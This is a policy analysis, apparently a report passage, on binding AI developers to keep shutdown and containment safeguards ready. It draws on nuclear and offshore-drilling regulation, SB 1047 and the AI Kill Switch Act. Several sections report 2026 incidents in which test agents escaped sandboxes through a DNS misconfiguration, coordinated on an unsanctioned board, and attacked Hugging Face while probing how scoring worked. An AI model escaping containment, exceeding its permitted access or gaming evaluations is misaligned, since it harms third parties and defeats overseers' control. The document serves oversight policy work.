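The study's benchmark pairs a capability threshold with a safeguard threshold, so that if a model reaches a given capability, the company's protection must reach a given standard. The study uses "containment" only for security that keeps people from stealing a model and keeps the model from copying itself out. On containment thresholds described in words, the technology company G42 scored 90%, and Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75%. Most of the others scored below 50%, and OpenAI scored 10% because it declined to state what level of security would be sufficient. Only two companies scored above zero for numerical thresholds.

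Scores for the security measures themselves followed a different pattern. Amazon scored 74%, OpenAI 40% and Meta 10%, while xAI and Naver scored zero. Meta had therefore described the protection it wanted but said little about how to achieve it, while OpenAI had listed measures without a standard to judge them by. An inspector would need both the standard and the measures. Companies gave even weaker evidence that their measures met the thresholds. Amazon scored 50% for using mathematical methods to verify some of its controls, and eight companies scored 10% or less.

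These scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. Companies also earn points for making a commitment even if the threshold is too lenient. The researchers disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the scores do not cover the February 2026 rewrite. The study is good evidence that an outsider could not have used these documents to decide which safeguards mattered most, but much weaker evidence about how secure each company was.

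### Four safeguards at one developer

A hypothetical developer trains agents with strong hacking skills and sells access to a chatbot. Its licence has three classes. Class A covers safeguards whose failure could lead to severe harm that no independent layer would reliably prevent in time. Class B covers safeguards whose failure could lead to severe harm that an independent layer would usually prevent in time. Class C covers items whose failure would not lead to severe harm.

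| Safeguard | What happens if it fails? | How often must it work? | Would another layer catch the failure? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent shutdown control | An escaped agent keeps attacking outside systems | Rarely | Probably not | A |
| Network limits on training | An agent reaches the internet while its behaviour is still uncertain | Constantly | Perhaps, but monitors and shutdown may act too late | A |
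| Misuse filter | A user gets dangerous help | Many times a day | Usually, through the model's own refusals and checks on accounts | B |
| Public model report | Outsiders learn less about the model | At each release | The regulator can ask for the information | C |

The class then fixes the duties. The intervals below are illustrative.

| Duty | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The regulator approves the design before use | Independent reviewers inside the company approve it | The responsible manager approves it |
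| Testing | Monthly and at full scale, with an outside witness once a year | Every three months, with new methods of attack | A yearly check for accuracy |
| Significant changes | The company waits for the regulator's consent | The company gives 14 days' notice, and the regulator may object | The company records the change |
| If the item stops working | The affected work stops at once | Work may continue for a short, fixed period with extra protection | The company repairs it by a set date |

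OpenAI already has something like the shutdown control. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company's "Control Room" can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't need its own switch. In class A, OpenAI would have to demonstrate to an outside witness that the system can stop output within 35 seconds while its agents are running at full scale. It would also need consent before redesigning the system.

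An incident on 20 September 2026 shows why network limits belong in the same class. A model in training used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

A busy engineer might reasonably regard a DNS setting as minor. The developer should therefore classify a change by what could happen if somebody got it wrong, as well as by the item it affects. Changing the colours on the shutdown control's screen would be a class C change to a class A safeguard, while changing its administrator password would need much more care.

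The misuse filter is in class B only while other layers can make up for its mistakes. If the model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, a single missed answer might be enough to cause harm, and the filter should move to class A because the model's capability has changed the answer to the question about harm. Class B testing would resemble a goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which was to find ways round its filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete in October 2026, nearly three months early. The company chose both the test and the date, whereas a licence would fix them.

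The public model report is in the lowest class, although the American state laws centre on publication. A report may alert an official to a missing safeguard. But a late report does not make an agent harder to stop, so a regulator with few inspectors should send them to check the shutdown control first.

### Grading without reliable failure rates

Critics can object that this approach imitates nuclear regulation without the data that supports it. American plants sort equipment using decades of records on pumps and valves, and AI developers have nothing comparable. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies defined acceptable risk by combining probability and severity. None scored above 10% for numerical standards on misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get round them. Even a company that adopted its rivals' best provisions would score only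 39% on risk analysis, and the researchers suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

More testing would only partly solve the problem. To show with 95% confidence that a shutdown control fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a developer would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row. Even then, the result would apply only if real emergencies resemble the tests, and they may not if an agent is trying to avoid shutdown. Capability levels are also uncertain. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted it has not always recognised a sharp acceleration in its model development straight away.

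The usual reply is that consequences alone can determine a safeguard's class. The developer assumes that the safeguard has failed and asks how bad the result could be, however unlikely the failure is. Nuclear practice partly supports this. ONR considers unmitigated consequences as well as likelihood, and the American rule requires plants to consider events that their risk models omit.

A dispute over American sorting criteria shows a problem with lowering a safety class because failures are rare. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission audited a proposal with 14 criteria and found areas that would have been rated as low significance even though more than 1 in 1,000 floods there would lead to core damage. If such a flood happened once in 10,000 years, the area would add a risk of only about 1 in 10 million per year, which looks negligible. But staff noted that a low rating would permit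 repairs with materials whose failure rates nobody knew. The rating would therefore make it harder to be sure that failures were rare, which was the assumption it depended on.

Grading safeguards by consequence alone could put them all in class A, because people can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any fault in a powerful AI system. The regulator would then be back to checking everything. It is more useful to count the further failures that would have to occur before anyone suffered severe harm. If there are none, the safeguard goes in class A. If an independent layer would also have to fail, it can go in class B. This method doesn't need precise failure rates, but it does need evidence that the other layer is independent, and Yang's tests of AI judges suggest that layers are often less independent than they look.

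If that evidence is missing, the safeguard should start in the higher class, and the developer should have to justify moving it down. Some safeguards would then get stricter treatment than they need, which costs money and slows work. But a developer that found the class A duties too heavy would have a commercial reason to collect the missing evidence.

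## Do other hazardous industries make emergency readiness binding?

Nuclear power and offshore drilling both have binding requirements for emergency readiness, though the duties vary in strength. British nuclear operators must keep emergency plans, working safety equipment and enough staff as conditions of their licences. American reactor owners must have equipment and strategies for accidents worse than the designers planned for, but their guidelines for dealing with a damaged core are voluntary. Oil companies cannot get a permit for most deepwater drilling until they show they have access to equipment for sealing a blown-out well.

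Emergency equipment, like the shutdown control in the hypothetical AI licence above, is almost always idle, so a company can let it decay without noticing any effect on daily work. Much the same happened to the voluntary guidelines at some American reactors.

### Plans, equipment and staff on British sites

Condition 11 requires the licensee to make and implement adequate arrangements for dealing with any emergency on the site and its effects. As under most of the conditions, ONR can approve parts of the plan, and the licensee then cannot change those parts without ONR's agreement. If the plan relies on an outside body, such as the local fire service, the licensee must consult that body while writing it. The licensee must also teach staff with emergency duties what to do and how to use the equipment.

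Condition 11 requires rehearsals but sets no minimum frequency. ONR may specify how often, when and how fully the licensee must rehearse the plan. Otherwise the licensee decides, so rehearsals could become rare if ONR lost interest.

Condition 27 requires safety mechanisms to be "in good working order" whenever the licensee operates, inspects, maintains or tests a plant, so the licensee can't switch off the protection during a test. It can still remove a duplicate pump for repair if the remaining equipment is "suitable and sufficient".

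Condition 28 requires the licensee to draw up a maintenance schedule for each plant and carry out every test within the intervals in that schedule. If the schedule requires a test of an emergency pump every three months, a licensee that waits four months breaches its licence even if the pump works, unless ONR has agreed to extend the interval. Qualified staff must do the test, and their supervisor must sign a dated report. If they find a problem that may affect safety, the licensee must act on it and investigate. Condition 30 requires the licensee to shut a plant down when a scheduled test requires it, so the licensee cannot skip the test to avoid losing production.

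The first paragraph of Condition 36 requires "adequate financial and human resources" for the safe operation of the site. This duty applies continuously, whereas the rest of the condition deals with changes to the organisation. A company that let its emergency team shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled could breach the first paragraph without deciding to reorganise. But the condition does not specify staff numbers or a sum of money, so the company and ONR could disagree about what is adequate.

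These conditions are good evidence that a regulator can make readiness legally binding. Judging how well companies comply requires inspection results, and American regulators have published some.

### How voluntary guidelines lapsed at American reactors

Severe accident management guidelines help reactor staff contain or reduce an accident that has already damaged the core. They belong to the fourth of the five levels of defence in depth. The American nuclear industry began a voluntary programme on managing such accidents in 1990. *Commission Voting Record* (2015), from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that in 1995 NRC staff accepted the programme in place of new requirements and plant owners filed written commitments to carry it out, and that every plant had guidelines by the end of 1998.

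When the NRC introduced a new inspection system in 2000, its staff decided not to inspect the guidelines regularly, because they were voluntary and had "no regulatory basis". The NRC checked them across the industry only after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Its inspectors used Temporary Instruction 2515/184 to check whether plants had maintained the guidelines, kept them available and trained staff to use them (NRC, 2011). The NRC published the results for all 104 operating reactors that June.

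| What inspectors looked for | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Guidelines kept in the technical support centre, generally the best place for using them | 97% |
| Guidelines kept in the control room | 89% |
| Guidelines kept in the emergency operations facility | 71% |
| Initial training for staff | 92% |
| Guidelines included periodically in emergency drills | 61% |
| Guidelines included in the plant's procedures for periodic review | 42% |

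Nearly every plant had done the one-off jobs of writing the guidelines and training staff, but the recurring jobs of review and drills had lapsed much more often. Only 42% of plants had regular reviews.

Commissioner Baran listed some of the worst cases from the inspection reports. One site had not revised its criteria for when to start using the guidelines since 1998, even though it had since made changes that affected them. At another, two of the four emergency directors had no training on the guidelines. A third had never fully adopted the original guidelines from the 1990s, had held no drill on them since 1998, and gave staff no refresher training.

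These lapses do not prove that the guidelines would have failed in an accident. The NRC's *Summary of Observations* for the inspection concludes that no single lapse was a significant safety issue and that staff generally seemed knowledgeable. The inspectors checked how the guidelines were maintained and did not see them used in an accident.

### Why the Commission left the guidelines voluntary

In 2015 NRC staff proposed making the guidelines mandatory. Three of the four commissioners who voted rejected the proposal, partly for legal reasons. NRC policy allows an industry initiative to replace regulation unless the measure is needed for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety the NRC must ensure. The majority did not think the guidelines were needed for adequate protection.

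The NRC normally cannot impose requirements beyond the minimum on existing plants unless it shows that the safety gain is substantial and worth the cost. The available estimates suggested a small gain, because they put the risk from severe accidents well below 0.1% of local people's risk of fatal cancer. The staff relied instead on stronger defence in depth, a benefit they could not quantify. Commissioner Svinicki objected that this argument could justify any safety requirement.

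Chairman Burns added that plants had corrected the lapses found in 2011. Their owners were also offering new written commitments to maintain and update the guidelines. He and Commissioner Ostendorff wanted NRC inspectors to check the guidelines periodically.

Baran, the dissenter, replied that the risk estimates came from work on a different rule. They covered only two types of reactor containment and left out some of the ways a core can melt. The industry had told the Commission that a requirement would add nothing to what plants were already doing. Baran concluded that making the guidelines mandatory would substantially improve safety at little or no extra cost. He also thought it made little sense to require emergency equipment without requiring the guidelines for using it after core damage.

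The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, claimed in *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* that the decision denied the NRC authority to review the guidelines or penalise deficient ones. The claim about review goes too far, because the majority's plan included inspections. A plant that broke a commitment could also receive a formal notice. But Ostendorff accepted that a voluntary initiative is "not directly enforceable", so an inspector who found an outdated guideline could record the problem but not directly force the owner to fix it.

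Every plant already had the guidelines, so the majority was right that only the extra reliability from making them binding counted as a benefit. Its alternative of written commitments was less convincing, because the written commitments owners filed in 1995 had lapsed. The main improvement in 2015 was the promise of inspections.

The cost-benefit test is also difficult for any late layer of protection to pass. The layer's estimated value depends on the chance that all the earlier layers fail, and Fukushima had given regulators reason to doubt their estimates of that chance. An AI regulator bound by the same test would have even more trouble, because it has no reliable failure rates for any layer.

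### The equipment that became mandatory

The Commission treated emergency equipment differently. At Fukushima, a tsunami more than 14 metres high disabled most of the plant's electrical power, including its backup supplies. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) describes the orders the agency issued on 12 March 2012, a year after the disaster. One required every plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed alternating-current power.

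The NRC imposed this duty by modifying the plants' licences. Most of the equipment and strategies were due to be in place by the end of 2016. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports that the commissioners did not approve the general regulation, 10 CFR 50.155, until 2019, by three votes to two. The NRC could act quickly on equipment because it could change the licences that the plants already held.

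By 2019 the regulation itself was cheap, at about $110,000 per site. That figure excludes what plants had already spent to comply with the orders, so it understates the cost of emergency readiness.

eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, the online text of the regulation, requires each plant to plan for losing all alternating-current power and, at most reactors, its normal access to cooling water at the same time. The plant must still be able to keep the core and the spent fuel cool and maintain the containment, or restore those functions. The plan must include getting help from off the site. A separate set of strategies covers explosions or fires that destroy large areas of the plant. The equipment for the power-loss plan must have enough capacity for the job, and the owner must train the people who would carry out either set of strategies.

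The regulation has three weaknesses as a readiness duty:

- The owner has to protect the equipment only against natural hazards as large as those in the plant's original design. A bigger flood could cause the accident and also wreck the emergency pumps.
- It contains no schedule for testing the equipment or practising the strategies. The version that NRC (2015) proposed would have required drills.
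- The owner may change how it complies without NRC approval, if it first shows that it will still meet the requirements and keeps a record. A British operator could not do this with an approved arrangement.

The legal duty brought inspections. NRC's *Temporary Instruction 2515/191 Revision 1* (2015) directed inspectors to confirm that plants had carried out the 2012 orders, whereas the voluntary guidelines had gone uninspected for more than a decade.

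A binding duty does not guarantee readiness, however. In spring 2011 the NRC also inspected plants' preparations for large fires, loss of power and flooding, many of which its rules already required. The NRC's *Summary of Observations* for that inspection reports a possible industry trend of failing to maintain equipment and strategies, and some owners had evidently neglected legally required preparations. As with the guidelines, no single failure was a significant safety issue, and plants had other strategies to fall back on.

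These two inspections don't show how much difference a legal duty makes. The inspectors asked different questions about different things, so the failure rates are not comparable. Regulators also tend to make the most important measures compulsory, and companies may look after important equipment better whatever the law requires. Attention also rose everywhere after Fukushima. Burns's claim that plants had fixed their voluntary guidelines by 2015 suggests that a public inspection can improve upkeep without a new duty. The best-supported benefit of a binding duty is that it gives inspectors a reason to look and the power to order repairs.

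### Access to a cap for a blown-out well

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig led to a months-long oil leak from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers had to build a capping stack, a large assembly of valves, during the emergency. They eventually stopped the flow by lowering the stack onto the wellhead and closing the valves.

A 2016 US regulation, 30 CFR 250.462, requires companies to arrange for this equipment in advance. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* explains that the wider package of rules incorporated earlier official guidance and recommendations from the Deepwater Horizon investigations.

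The rule, as set out in the eCFR, applies to floating rigs and to wells that have their main safety valves on the sea floor. The company must first assume a bad case in which the well is completely open and full of oil or gas. It then works out whether a cap could seal the well without oil breaking out through the surrounding seabed. If not, the company must also plan to capture the oil that keeps flowing.

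The company must have "access to and the ability to deploy" whatever equipment this analysis calls for. It must also describe its arrangements to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the federal offshore safety regulator, and get them approved before it can receive a drilling permit, so the approval works like a hold point for readiness.

The rule requires access to containment equipment, not ownership, so companies can share it. Two consortia give Gulf operators access by contract, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Salazar orders first deepwater gulf oil containment exercise*. The Marine Well Containment Company deployed its capping stack from storage near Houston in an exercise. The Helix Well Containment Group relies partly on ships and equipment that work in the Gulf every day, so crews are in place and the machinery is running.

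Sharing makes sense for expensive equipment that any one company will probably never need. But a fault in a shared capping stack can leave every company that relies on it without protection, and if two blowouts happened at once, one company could have to wait.

BSEE tested both consortia with full-scale drills in which crews lowered a capping stack to a dummy wellhead on the sea floor.

| | Marine Well Containment Company, July 2012 | Helix Well Containment Group, April–May 2013 |
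|---|---|---|
| Depth of water | Nearly 7,000 feet | More than 5,000 feet |
| Test pressure | 10,000 pounds per square inch | 8,400 pounds per square inch |
| Result | Passed | Passed |
| Difficulty | Trouble securing the mats under a hydraulic unit, which crews worked around | Rough weather stopped work for two days |

BSEE's *Deepwater Containment Drill Update* (2012) reports that the crews took just under five days to deploy and attach the stack in 2012. Building and attaching one at Macondo took months. Having the device already built probably accounted for most of the time saved. The drill also uncovered the problem with the mats, which an inspection of the company's paperwork might well have missed.

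The drills were easier than a real blowout because no oil was flowing from the dummy wellhead. BSEE called the 2012 exercise "unannounced", but the company knew that one was coming. The Department of the Interior had publicly ordered it for that summer in *Salazar Directs Deepwater Oil and Gas Containment Exercise*, and BSEE staff had been choosing the equipment since May. BSEE also described the 2013 drill as unannounced, although the Interior Secretary had said in 2012 that the Helix group would later hold a similar exercise. Both exercises came before the 2016 rule, so they cannot show whether its wording improved anything, but they do show that a regulator can make companies prove that shared equipment works at full scale.

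### Five choices in drafting a readiness duty

The precedents differ on points that anyone drafting a similar duty would have to settle. The table also includes the stricter American rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, where sea ice and distance make help slow to arrive. In August 2026, the Interior Department proposed revising those rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens", according to PolicyRisk's *Interior Dept. Cuts Oil Drilling Paperwork*.

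| Choice | British nuclear conditions | US reactors (50.155) | US deepwater drilling (250.462) | US Arctic exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the equipment or have access to it? | Not specified | Not specified; the plan must include outside help | Access and the ability to deploy it | Own it or have a contract for it |
| Named equipment or a required function? | Function | Mostly function | Function, with examples | Named equipment |
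| Response time | None | None | None | 24 hours for a capping stack to arrive; 7 days for other containment equipment |
| Test interval | Set in the licensee's schedule | None | At most 104 days for working parts and 210 days for pressure tests of capping stacks | Monthly for capping stacks in dry storage |
| Must work stop if equipment is missing? | Yes, without sufficient working safety mechanisms | Not specified | No automatic stop; the company must ask for a fresh evaluation | No automatic stop |

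**Ownership or access.** Because a right of access depends on the contract behind it, the Arctic rules require proof of a contract that makes people or equipment available around the clock during the riskier stages of drilling. Access suits a capping stack, which a ship can carry to many wells. It would suit an AI shutdown control less well, because the control has to be built into each developer's systems.

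An inspector can easily check whether a company has a capping stack, but a law that names one may exclude a better device. The Arctic rules therefore let a company propose an alternative if it can show that the alternative protects at least as well. The deepwater rule instead requires the ability to contain a blowout, then lists equipment that might provide it. Both approaches allow new technology, and both require officials who can judge whether a substitute is good enough.

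**Response time.** A deadline needs a clear start and finish. The Arctic limit for a capping stack runs from the loss of control of the well until the stack arrives, so a company could meet it and still take days to seal the well. The separate limit for relief wells is better because it covers plugging the well. The company must have a second rig that can drill a new well and permanently plug the old one within 45 days, or sooner if ice is expected. The deepwater rule sets no deadline, so "the ability to deploy" could mean five days or five weeks.

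The **test interval** limits how long a hidden fault can last. If a capping stack develops a fault once in ten years on average, and only a test reveals it, testing every 104 days would leave each fault unnoticed for 52 days on average. The stack would then be out of action about 1.4% of the time, compared with 5% if tests were yearly. These numbers are invented and assume that the test catches every fault.

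An independent third party must witness the pressure tests, and so must BSEE if it is available. The company gives BSEE at least 21 days' notice, which helps inspectors attend but also gives the company time to prepare. On offshore facilities where poisonous hydrogen sulphide gas may be present, everyone must also take part in a drill at least once every seven days.

Whether a rule requires work to stop has the greatest effect on what a company does when equipment breaks. Offshore, a company that lacks enough drilling fluid to control the well must suspend drilling. If its approved containment equipment goes out of service, it must contact BSEE for a new evaluation but is not required to stop in the meantime. A likely reason is that drilling fluid prevents blowouts every day, while containment equipment such as a capping stack is useful only after a blowout has happened.

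That reasoning conflicts with the principle that a plant may not run without one of its defences, even if the others still work. But an automatic stop could be excessive if another consortium can supply a stack the next day. The drafter could instead set a deadline for repairing or replacing the equipment and require work to stop if the deadline is missed. British power stations already use time limits like this for missing feed pumps.

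## Can an AI developer be bound to keep containment procedures and equipment ready?

A legislature can require an AI developer to keep containment procedures and equipment ready, and two American bills have proposed this. California's legislature passed the first in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The second, the AI Kill Switch Act, reached Congress in July 2026 and would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models. Drafting the duty is the hard part. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, so a duty that starts when a company sells a model may start too late. A company can also have a shutdown switch for years without discovering that it doesn't work.

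### California's vetoed shutdown duty

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied, broadly, to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model and any modified versions of it, as long as the developer controlled them. The developer would also have had to describe in writing when it would order a shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

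Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had a similar duty to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run such a model. The developer and the cluster operator could then have stopped the same model by different means, so a fault in the developer's switch would not necessarily have disabled the operator's.

The duty began before training, so it would have covered an unreleased model under test. Its main weakness was the word "promptly", which could mean a minute or a day.

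Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by cost and size, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. He objected more to which models the bill covered than to the idea that developers should be able to shut down their own models. But SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, does not require developers to have that ability.

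### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The official House record lists it as H.R. 9917, with the same long title as a draft of 13 July that Lieu had posted. That draft, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence agency. The draft sorts the possible contents of those rules as follows.

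| What the developer would be able to do | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output | Required |
| End users' access to the model | Required |
| Suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use, whether the company or the Secretary identified it | Required |
| Shut the model down | Required |
| Slow the model, or reduce its users' access or its computing power | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
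| Disable or restrict one capability | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Suspend the model | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version | The Secretary must consider requiring it |
| Meet a published standard for shutting down | Voluntary |
| Test the switch, rehearse its use and keep trained staff | No provision |

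The graduated measures in the middle of the table would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk, and would match its severity and urgency. They are useful because a company that can only switch everything off will hesitate to do so over a doubtful alarm. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the Act would establish this graduated framework. Under the draft, however, the Secretary could consider the measures and lawfully decide against them.

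The rules are due 90 days after enactment, but CISA has 180 days to publish its standards for a shutdown. Developers could therefore be bound by the rules for three months before they see the standards, which they would be free to ignore.

The lack of a testing requirement is a more serious weakness. The draft lets the Secretary investigate and demand documents, but the only check it requires comes after an emergency order, when officials verify that the company has obeyed. A technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is reasonable for a company that tests its controls every week, but a company that never tests them may not discover a fault until an emergency, and the 30 days would start only then.

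The draft also doesn't mention training, which SB 1047 covered explicitly. "Stop inference" would probably cover much of training, because an agent in training has to produce output to learn from the results. "Shut down" could cover the rest, but the draft doesn't define the phrase.

The duty applies to a company that operates an AI system, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must have required more than $100 million worth of computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the revenue as coming from "a model". If that reading is right, a model released in March would have earned nothing in the previous year, and the duty might not apply to it until the following January. If the test counts a company's combined revenue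 from its large models, the duty would cover the leading developers from the start. CISA would revise these definitions every year and could settle the question.

Supporters argue that the duty would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group quoted by Lieu's office, expects developers with reliable controls to release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. That may be true of controls that customers can see. The prospect of faster releases and more customers is less likely to persuade a company to spend money on stopping unreleased agents, since most of the people those agents might attack are not its customers.

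Like other bills in this Congress, H.R. 9917 lapses in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, but the draft fits the facts of the attack poorly. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything. Its sponsors therefore could not have written it with the attack in mind.

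The attack began in a restricted environment where OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills. The agents reached the open internet and then the production systems that Hugging Face's customers use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (METR, August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to Virtualization Review, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked.

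OpenAI would almost certainly come under the Act because it earns far more than $500 million from its models. It is less clear whether the duty would extend to all the agents. Lieu's office names only GPT-5.6 Sol, but Virtualization Review refers to "test models", some of which OpenAI may not have released. The draft defines a covered model by the cost of its computing power and does not require it to be on sale. A regulator could therefore argue that a covered company must be able to shut down all its large models. The company could reply that the definition of a covered company refers only to models it offers to others. A developer that kept all its models for internal use would not be covered on either reading.

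The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. Under the draft, loss of control, concealment from a monitor and interference with a shutdown count as incidents only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means adversarial testing. The exclusion has a good reason behind it, because testers provoke sabotage and deception on purpose, and companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report every success to the government.

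The Hugging Face attack started in a structured test and ended on another company's servers. The government could argue that the test stopped when the agents left the controlled environment, since the draft's definition of red-teaming requires one. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such requirement, and that the agents were still working on their assigned task. The wording supports either argument. The three breaches Anthropic disclosed also happened during evaluations and would raise the same problem.

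The much smaller DNS incident of 20 September might be easier to bring under the Act. "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that the agent queried an outside chatbot during training. Training is not obviously a structured test, so this could count as loss of control even if an attack by 700 agents did not. The sponsors could fix this inconsistency by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

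If the attack fell outside the definition, OpenAI would not have had to report it under the Act and the Secretary could not have ordered a shutdown. The standing duty to maintain a switch would still have applied, at least for any model OpenAI was already selling. But a switch alone would have done little good. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, when it moved to contain them.

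The attack was discovered nine days after it started, whereas OpenAI's Control Room reportedly needs only 35 seconds to stop its research models. A readiness duty therefore has to cover recognising an emergency, including quickly checking whether a stranger's complaint matches something the company's agents have been doing. The draft contains no duty to monitor agents.

### Powers to stop in Britain

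Parliament has mainly asked who should be able to order a halt. In December 2025, City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's campaign for binding rules. Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, wanted powerful models to have off switches. After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough and what ministers had discussed with developers about agents that bypass containment (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

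The fullest answer so far is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by another group of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including insufficient control over containment, training and internal use before release, and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, has no regulatory powers and depends on companies' cooperation.

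A House of Commons select committee recommends an AI safety and security bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks could not be controlled. It could also require independent checks of a company's safety claims, and a material change in a model's capabilities or safeguards would trigger a new assessment. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but MPs heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it.

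These powers would cover the period in which the Hugging Face attack began, which the Kill Switch Act may not cover. However, a regulator's power to order a pause depends on the company's ability to carry it out. If a developer needs two days to find every copy of an agent, a suspension order will take two days to work. A British bill would need to let the regulator order a pause and also require developers to be ready to carry it out.

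A readiness duty would also have to account for where developers are based. The committee notes that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Data centres in Britain are easier to regulate. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister explained that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already brings them into scope because of the cyber risks they face. Amendments to that bill would require data centres to have shutdown equipment and run emergency exercises, which is much closer to a readiness duty than anything in the committee's list of powers.

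Like SB 1047's rule for computing clusters, the idea has the advantage that an operator can cut power or network connections without relying on the developer's software or a foreign developer's goodwill. But one building may serve hundreds of customers, and its operator usually can't see what their programs are doing. Cutting off a whole hall to stop one agent could also stop a hospital's records system. The equipment would be far more useful if developers had to tell the data centre in advance which machines their agents were using.

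The government carried the bill over from the previous parliamentary session, and in October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) still described the bill's protections as proposed. *Guardrails for growth* then found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, so no such duty was in force by mid-November.

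The government's own plans are mostly international. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for an agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". He wants it to be part of a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and to work with the AI Security Institute, but they are free to decline.

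### What developers managed to halt in 2026

Developers stopped a great deal of work in 2026 without any law requiring it. This is good evidence against a claim that opponents of a readiness duty might make, that frontier development is too complex or too competitive to stop.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training aimed at deployment, according to "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (Axios, August 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (Anthropic, August 2026).

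OpenAI's 11-day halt in September was broader, because it also covered tool-using inference for the company's most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A halt can apply to finished products too. Lieu's office says that in 2026 the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities, and calls this an awkward use of the law.

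These cases show that a developer can stop one kind of work and continue with others. OpenAI could distinguish training for deployment from other training, and models that use tools from models that only produce text. A licence condition could use the same distinctions, and a company could hardly call them unworkable.

These pauses are weaker evidence that a company could stop in an emergency. Managers ordered most of them after an incident was over, when they had time to plan. A company that can wind down a training programme over a day may still be unable to stop hundreds of hostile agents in a minute. The companies also decided when to start again. Their pauses show that halting is technically and commercially possible, but the next one may come when stopping would put a company at a greater competitive disadvantage.

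### What a full duty would contain

The Kill Switch Act would require a switch, but a switch is useful only if someone notices the emergency, has the authority to act, and can work while the company's own systems are compromised. The table draws on the American bills and the incidents of 2026 to give an illustrative minimum for each thing a developer would need.

| What must be ready | Illustrative minimum | What could happen without it |
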